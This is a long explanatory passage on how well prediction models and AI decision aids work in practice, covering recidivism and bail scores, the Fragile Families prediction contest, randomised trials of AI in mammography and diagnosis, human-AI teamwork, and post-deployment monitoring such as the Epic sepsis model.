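The first column largely reproduces the original result. In the second, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS, but COMPAS was only as accurate as predicting that nobody would be violent. The participants overestimated the risk, although the instructions repeatedly stated how rare violence was. Those who got feedback became less inclined to predict violence.

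The other two sets of cases came with scores from another widely used tool, the LSI-R. Some participants saw a short description, and others also saw ten more risk factors, such as employment and drinking. The extra information hardly changed people's accuracy, though the researchers had expected it might make them less accurate. The statistical model ranked defendants better because it used the new facts.

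Lin and colleagues consider a policy of supervising the half of offenders who seem most likely to reoffend. In a set of 1,954 people on probation, 9% went back to prison. Participants who read the longer descriptions placed 58% of those who returned in the riskier half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R placed 74% of them there and the new model 80%. In a smaller set of 311 people, the figures were 57% for the participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the new model. Only about 90 people in that set reoffended, so the LSI-R's lead over the participants amounts to four or five people.

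The two studies agree more than the dispute suggests. Given a few good predictors, people rank defendants about as well as a simple formula does. They do worse than the formula when they must combine many facts, or when the outcome is rare and they aren't told whether their predictions were right. Both conditions are usually present in real bail and parole decisions. Lin and colleagues also left out the irrelevant information that people see in court, so their experiment may still overstate how well people predict.

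Farid replied in Scientific American that judges and probation officers have years of experience, which the participants lacked. Neither experiment tested professionals, so neither shows whether that experience helps. His co-author Julia Dressel objected that accuracy of 65–70% is too low for decisions about jail, regardless of whether people or algorithms predict better. The best test of whether better data and methods could raise that accuracy much comes from outside the courts.

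### One dataset, 160 teams

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed parents, teachers and the children themselves, tested the children and visited their homes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, turned the study into a contest. They gave the entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

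- the child's school grades;
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- whether the family had been evicted;
- how much material hardship the household faced;
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job;
- whether the carer had taken part in job training.

Entrants also got the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, to train their models. The organisers kept the other half for scoring, and held part of it back until the contest was over. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them made with machine learning. The measure was

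R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of always predicting the average)

where 0 means that the model is no better than the average and 1 means that it is perfect. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 removes a fifth of the squared error, but the typical error falls by only about 11%. If always guessing the average grade misses by 0.70 points, the best model misses by about 0.63. At 0.05, the typical error falls by 2.5%.

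For comparison, the organisers used a standard statistical model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this model, and many of the others did worse.

A model with a low R² can still be useful for some purposes. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will face eviction, and a model picks out 100 families, 20 of whom will face it. The model's R² is only about 0.04, but a charity that could help 100 families would reach 20 of the 60 instead of the six it would reach on average by choosing at random. The other 80 families would receive help they didn't need, which does them no harm. But if an agency used an equally accurate list to decide which children to take into care, it would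 be wrong about most of the children on the list.

### Error that better methods cannot remove

The 160 teams used different techniques but made similar predictions. For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams did badly on the same families, mainly those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or low grades. This suggests that the choice of technique was not the main problem.

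Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and interviewed them at length. They combined the interviews with a standard way of dividing up a model's average squared error:

total error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such people. Suppose 100 families give the same answers to every survey question, and 20 of them face eviction. The best possible prediction for each is 20%, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. A model that predicts 30% scores 0.17. More training data or a better method could remove the extra 0.01, but only new information about the families could lower the 0.16.

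Error is therefore "irreducible" only for a particular dataset. If a survey misses something important or measures it badly, another question could fix that. But the last interview is at age nine, so it can't record later causes, such as a death in the family when the child is 12. Adding questions without adding families also gives a model more chances to learn accidental patterns.

The contest can't show how much of the error was irreducible and how much was learning error. The teams' similar predictions are consistent with a high irreducible error, but all the teams learned from the same 2,100 or so families, so they may also have shared the same learning error. A much larger dataset would help to separate the two. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on records of jobs, income and health from Denmark's national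 registers, treating each life as a sequence of events much as a language model treats a text. The model predicted early death much better than the other models tested, which is evidence that scale can help with some outcomes. However, death in middle age often follows recorded illness, and the paper didn't compare the model with doctors.

*The Book of Life Approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for turning Dutch register data into written life stories that a language model can read. So far the method is a way to prepare data, and it has not been shown that language models predict life outcomes more accurately.

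### Bail and the missing outcomes

Even a modestly accurate prediction might improve on judges' current decisions. At a bail hearing, a judge has to decide quickly whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their model used age, the current charge and the past record to predict who would miss a court date if released.

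Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released then missed court. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missing court in these figures, but new offences also fell in the simulation. The release rule could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

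These gains are hard to verify because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed, a problem known as selective labels. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court if released.

The missing outcomes for jailed defendants matter because judges see things that aren't in the data. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and 60 of them have relatives in the courtroom. If all 100 were released, 10% of those 60 would miss court, as would half of the other 40. If the judge releases the 60 and jails the 40, the data show that people with this record miss court 10% of the time. A model trained on the data would recommend releasing all 100, of whom 26 would miss court. It would look better than the judge only because nobody had recorded what the judge saw.

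Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others:

1. Judges who work in the same courthouse at similar times receive broadly similar cases, since the shift schedule largely determines who hears which case.
2. The researchers grouped the judges by the share of defendants they released.
3. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known.
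4. They had the model jail the riskiest of these defendants, on paper, until the share released matched that of a stricter group of judges.
5. They compared the missed court dates among those who remained with the number among defendants whom the stricter judges had released.

For example, suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 14 do. The strict judges jail ten more people and prevent four missed court dates. If six of the ten people the model ranks riskiest among the lenient judges' 90 missed court, jailing those ten instead would have prevented six. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the lenient judges released all ten.

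The method assumes that the judges heard similar cases. If strict judges sat mostly on nights with more serious arrests, they would look worse than they are. The method also tests only the effect of jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released. It can't show what would happen if the model freed people whom even those judges had jailed.

The 24.7% and 41.9% figures do involve freeing such people, so they depend on a stronger assumption. The researchers estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. When they repeated the simulation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the gains were smaller but still sizeable. The evidence that there would be gains is therefore stronger than the evidence for their exact size.

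Another of their tests suggests why the judges did badly. A program that predicted what judges would usually do, and followed that prediction consistently, did better than the judges. What the judges saw in the courtroom that wasn't in the record seems to have misled them more than it helped, which fits Grove and colleagues' finding on interviews.

Courts might get much of the benefit of machine learning from a checklist. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built short checklists for bail decisions that a judge could score mentally. The checklists did significantly better than judges and about as well as a machine learning model that used all the available information.

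### Whether a score should decide

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that it is usually illegitimate to predict a person's future with machine learning and use that prediction to decide how to treat them. They looked at eight uses, from bail to hiring, and argue that the same flaws recur because of the approach, not careless engineering.

Several of those flaws appear in the evidence on reoffending. Developers want to predict crime but have data on arrests. They train a model on one population and sell it for use on another. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and errors can fall more heavily on one group. People who know how a score works can change their answers to improve it. Giving people a real chance to contest their scores takes more time and staff, and saving money was one of the reasons for using scores.

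Critics' most basic objection is that a good prediction doesn't show what to do, and that the decision may change the outcome. A defendant who is likely to miss court because of a night job may need a reminder or a later hearing, but a risk score does not distinguish that defendant from one who plans to flee. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) proposes that researchers in criminal justice use data to find which interventions reduce a person's risk, instead of treating the risk as fixed. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that scores don't remove human discretion, because people still choose what to predict and how to respond to each score.

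Wang, Kapoor and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof, and offer questions that a developer should be able to answer before a tool affects anyone. They do not conclude that every such system must be abandoned.

A defender of the score can reply that judges already decide bail by prediction, so removing the score leaves only the judge's private guess, which has most of the same faults. Judges also learn from arrests instead of crimes and make more mistakes about some groups. They are harder to audit, because nobody can rerun a judge on 10,000 old cases with one fact changed. Requiring proof from the developer but not from the judge would protect judges' own predictions, which did worse in New York.

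This reply is convincing where the law requires a prediction, as it did for bail in New York. It is much weaker where an official could decide on other grounds. A court can base a sentence on what a person has done, and a city can offer help to every tenant who falls behind on rent, without ranking anyone by what they might do. Even for bail, the simulated gains depend on judges following the model's ranking, and only trials that give judges the scores can show whether they do.

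## Randomised trials of models in use

A randomised trial can show how judges react to a risk score, which old court records can't do if the judges never saw the score. Researchers show the score to the judge for a random half of the defendants and withhold it for the rest. The two halves then differ only by chance in age, criminal record and anything nobody wrote down. If clearly more defendants in one half return to court, showing the judge the score caused the difference.

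A randomised trial of a model in use measures what people do once they have the model's answers, including when they ignore a correct warning or follow a false one, whereas comparisons on stored cases measure only the answers. Even a superhuman model would have no effect in a trial if every doctor ignored it.

### 105,934 mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence of a benefit comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each completed mammogram to one of two reading procedures (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a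 commercial AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to look at the image before turning the marks on. They made every decision about whom to recall for further tests. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

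The table leaves out 19 women whom the researchers excluded from the analysis. Its last row comes from the trial's final report.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |

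Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those in the control group. They recalled 83 more women, and the number of recalled women who had cancer was 76 higher, so there were only seven more false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection is 9% to 51%, so its exact size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

This trial was a success for radiologists working with a model, but it does not show that the model reads mammograms better than they do. Transpara put about 1% of the mammograms in a special top category, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 39% of these women. Recalling the other 400 or so, most of them presumably healthy, would have raised the number of recalls by more than a third.

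The benefit may also depend on how a clinic uses the model. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised detection by only 4–5%. Those studies may have used weaker software, but the radiologists in them also saw less of the AI's information while reading. Within MASAI, the gain seemed to grow over time. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, detection was about 20% higher with AI, a difference that was not quite significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the system and came to trust it more. That is plausible, but the two figures are close enough that chance could also explain the change.

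### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers may not reduce harm to women. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Diagnosing one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery the woman did not need. A model that was good at finding these tumours would detect more cancers without helping anyone.

Interval cancers are a better measure. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, or within two years if no further screening is planned. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that they tend to be aggressive. If a new procedure catches dangerous tumours earlier, fewer should appear in the interval. Harmless tumours don't affect this count, because they cause no symptoms that would send someone to a doctor.

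Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction with a confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's stated aim was to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. It narrowly succeeded, but did not establish that the rate was lower. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), rightly calls the reduction nonsignificant, but Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the reduction a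 clinically relevant improvement.

A larger trial could settle the matter, but if the true reduction is 12%, it would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Gommers and colleagues also found a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with the detection count. For the AI group it was 338/(338 + 82). If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, including any that were harmless.

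Counting both kinds together, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of tumours should have been growing in each. Some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be due to chance, some may be overdiagnosis, and some are probably tumours that ordinary screening would have found two years later, when they were larger. The types of tumour support the last explanation. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive (they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue), and the two groups had equal numbers of the lowest-grade non-invasive tumours. The next round of screening would be a better test, because if AI had found tumours early, the AI group should then have fewer large ones.

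A model's benefit in a trial can be much smaller than its results on stored mammograms suggest. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. These included 200 from women who later had an interval cancer, and the system gave 90 of them its highest score. This suggests it might have caught nearly half of the cancers that two radiologists had missed. In MASAI, the estimated reduction in interval cancers was 12%, and there may have been no reduction at all.

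The two countries' programmes differ, but the main reason is probably that most women with a high score do not have cancer. In Norway, the system gave its top score to 11,963 mammograms, but only 732 came from women whose cancer was found by screening or appeared within two years. A radiologist who sees nothing wrong in a flagged image knows that the woman is most likely healthy. Recalling all such women would catch a few more cancers but frighten many more who are healthy.

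### Doctors with access to GPT-4

A mammography system points at something for a radiologist to examine, whereas a language model that suggests a diagnosis gives the doctor an argument to assess. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model helps doctors diagnose. They recruited 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. All the doctors could use their normal reference works, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

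For each case the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and the next steps they would take. Graders scored the answers without knowing which doctors had used the model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the cases without a doctor, and it scored 92%.

Doctors with access to a system that outscored them by a wide margin therefore did about as well as doctors without it. The doctors with access did use it, as every surviving chat record shows. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have known how to question it well. The researchers had carefully refined their own instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors had no training in writing them, and seven of the 25 with access had used such a model at most once.

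GPT-4's score of 92% probably overstates how much better it was at diagnosis. Many of the points were for listing relevant findings, which a language model does thoroughly in seconds and a hurried doctor may skip. The model was also scored on only six cases, with three attempts at each. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit to doctors, since the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better.

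Other trials have found clear benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored more than six points higher than those with ordinary references. A 2026 trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found a much larger effect among 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model and none of those without made the correct diagnosis.

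Beginners have more to gain from a model and may be more willing to accept its answer. But these figures compare people who had a model with people who didn't. A student who copied every answer would improve just as much as one who thought about it, so the results don't show that the students contributed anything themselves.

### The public with a chatbot

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before, or instead of, seeing a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source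 they liked.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the ten test scenarios directly. People who used the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right action at most 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues attribute the failure to the exchange between person and model. A model given a complete description can reason about all of it, but a worried person has to guess which symptoms to mention and then pick out the right suggestion from the reply. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the problem. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's diagnostic test, in which no real patient answered the questions. The three chatbots date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions,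 but only another trial with real users can show whether people would answer them well.

### A risk score for judges

The first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and record to estimate the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the score before deciding between release on a signature and cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,900 of the trial's early cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

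Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. They found little effect on racial differences.

A judge's decisions may stay the same because the judge ignored the score, or because the score usually agreed with what the judge was going to do anyway. A later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), suggests that following the score more closely would not have helped. The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and decisions made by the score alone would have been worse than the judge's.

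The Wisconsin result conflicts with the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York. Their model learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, so it may have been better than Wisconsin's nine-item score. But the gains would also require judges to follow the model, and the Wisconsin score, which judges were free to disregard, changed very little.

### When a person and a model do better together

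People who work with a model can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 75%, and that their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 67.5% of cases, only the model is right in 22.5%, and only the doctor is right in 7.5%. Let *a* be the share of the model's correct advice that the doctor accepts when the doctor's own answer was wrong. Let *b* be the share of its wrong advice that the doctor rejects when the doctor's own answer was right. Then

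accuracy together = 67.5% + *a* × 22.5% + *b* × 7.5%

A doctor who always knew when to follow the model would reach 97.5%. One who chose correctly in 70% of disagreements, both when the model was right and when the doctor was, would reach 88.5%, far better than working alone but slightly worse than the model. Even a doctor who rejected all the bad advice would have to accept more than two thirds of the good advice to beat the model.

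*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a fake review, while tasks where they created something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

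Adding the AI tended to help where people outperformed it, and adding people tended to hurt where the AI outperformed them. People who are good at a task are probably also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. The users of a superhuman model are by definition worse at the task than the model, so this pattern suggests that involving them would tend to hurt performance. However, the experiments ended in mid-2023, so few of them used anything like a current language model, and an average over such varied tasks can't predict the result for a particular clinic.

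As a counterexample, people playing with the help of chess programs consistently won tournaments between 2005 and 2008, even though the programs were already better than any human player. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated such teams to see where the advantage might come from. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with a version of Leela of similar strength. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them.

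Maia alone scored 0.40 points per game against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 0.35, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With a strong chess program as manager, the team scored between 0.48 and 0.50. It scored 0.54 with a manager that was not given the rules of chess but learned from experience which partner to rely on in which positions. It scored 0.80 with a manager that could look ahead by simulating both partners and the opponent. The realistic managers, which could not run such simulations, therefore missed most of the possible benefit of combining the two. When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with much stronger versions, the realistic managers no longer improved on Leela alone, but the simulating manager still did.

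The simulation involved no people. The team barely improved when the manager became a far better chess player, but it improved more when the manager learned about the partners' strengths. A hospital may likewise gain more from showing doctors where a model tends to fail than from choosing the best diagnosticians to supervise it.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their judgements. The AI's probabilities did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The probabilities helped when the AI's predictions were confident and made the radiologists' judgements worse when the predictions were uncertain.

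The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with their own, which is under-reliance. They also wrongly treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the image, and a radiologist and an AI each raise that to 70% because of the same shadow. The right answer is still about 70%, because the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will arrive at 84%.

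Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help. The MASAI trial partly followed this approach. Transpara alone determined which mammograms needed a second reader, which accounted for most of the work saved. But radiologists also saw its scores and marks, and the trial can't show how many of the extra cancers they would have found without that help.

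Changing how a model presents its advice may also help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected how accurately physicians diagnosed radiology cases. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which raising a model's accuracy could make the team of person and model less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the model would fail. Kulveit and colleagues want developers to test people and models together before deployment. They accept that this is slow and expensive, and would keep cheap benchmarks for screening early versions.

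### Rare harms, new versions and other hospitals

Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss a rare harm. If a harm never occurs among 53,043 women, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17,700, or up to 57 women a year in a programme that screens a million annually. Researchers also have to know what to look for. In MASAI they counted missed cancers and false alarms, but two years of follow-up for each woman is too short to measure deaths decades later, or whether radiologists lose skill after long use of the system.

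New versions of the software also come out before trials finish. MASAI began in 2021 with version 1.7 of Transpara, and its main result appeared in January 2026. Version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024. When Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on the Norwegian mammograms, the AUC rose from 0.908 with version 1.7 to 0.928 with version 2.1, and the share of screen-detected cancers that got the highest score rose from 87% to 94%.

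The new version was no better for interval cancers. It gave the highest score to 89 of the 200, compared with 90 for the old version, after raising 23 to that score and dropping 24 from it. It also gave the highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake, 31% instead of 25%. If radiologists trust the new scores as much as the old ones, false alarms could rise. Running the two versions on old mammograms can't show whether they would, because the radiologists in those records never saw either score.

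MASAI's results may not carry over to other hospitals. All the women in the trial lived in one part of Sweden, and the sites used one make of mammography machine. The radiologists were experienced and recalled only about 2% of women, whereas a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite had a recall rate above 6%. The trial didn't record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the system worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups. In countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to save, so the benefit would have to come from finding more cancers. There would also be no second radiologist to catch mistakes that the first radiologist and the system make together.

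## The record of deployed systems

Ordinary use exposes a model to hospitals, streets and people that no trial included. Monitoring that use can reveal a harm that affects one person in 100,000, or a habit users have developed, such as acting on the model's answer without checking it.

The main weakness of records from deployed systems is that they lack the control group a randomised trial provides. If fewer patients die after a hospital switches a model on, the cause may be the model or a milder flu season.

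A model that works can even appear to fail when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop an infection, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 infections. The hospital's records then show 10 infections among the 100, so the model seems to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this with a published hospital model. The model's AUC fell as simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. The paper proposes a correction, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and has so far been tested only in simulations.

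Many harms also go unreported or are reported with little detail. American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 such reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. No report gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Two reports were filed as deaths, but both deaths were reported to be unrelated to the device. Nobody recorded how often each device was used, so a device with many reports may be dangerous, widely used or made by a company that reports problems more diligently than others.

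Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem, though they too depend on someone noticing a fault. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 recalls among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of that gap came from other differences between the devices. For a typical device, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and both estimates had wide margins of error.

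### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and it can kill within days. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Because the model was proprietary, hospitals had little evidence of its performance for several years except Epic's own figures, which put its AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

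In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where it had an AUC of 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model also found few cases that doctors were neglecting, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

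The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated their onset from the doctors' response, such as an order for antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it helps little with the cases they overlook. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

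Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four American health systems that had each made that adjustment. For each system, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it was scored on.

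| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, including those where the old one did best (its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84). The new version also kept most of its accuracy on predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, which is an improvement because the old version's predictions mostly followed what doctors had already done.

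Staff still have to deal with many false alarms, since a hospital would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The exclusion of some patients (last column of the table) is also a serious limitation. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, they were nearly a third of all cases.

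Part of the measured accuracy may also be circular, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model saves lives.

In August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

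### Valid here, useless there

Some of those organisations may have a good reason to keep the old version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A bad result in Ann Arbor therefore doesn't prove the model is useless in a small community hospital.

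Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, make this a general argument. They imagine a large hospital, A, with a model that helps staff prevent outbreaks by predicting which patients will catch a contagious gut infection. A rural partner, hospital B, adopts the model and gets poor results, because the model learned to predict infections under A's programme of restricting antibiotics, and B has no such programme. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for A to stop using the model, since it still benefits A's patients.

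They go further and argue that requiring a single model to work in every hospital can make care worse. Local habits, such as when doctors order a test, often help predict a patient's outcome. A developer who removes everything specific to one hospital may produce a model that is mediocre in all of them. In their view, a hospital should ask whether the model works on its own current patients, whether it is right for the right reasons, and whether it keeps working. If hospital A dropped its antibiotics policy, it would have to update the model.

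The argument is sound, and the results from Epic's second version partly support it. The four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. The argument also means that vendors can't justify selling one finished model to hundreds of hospitals on the usual grounds, and that each buyer has work to do.

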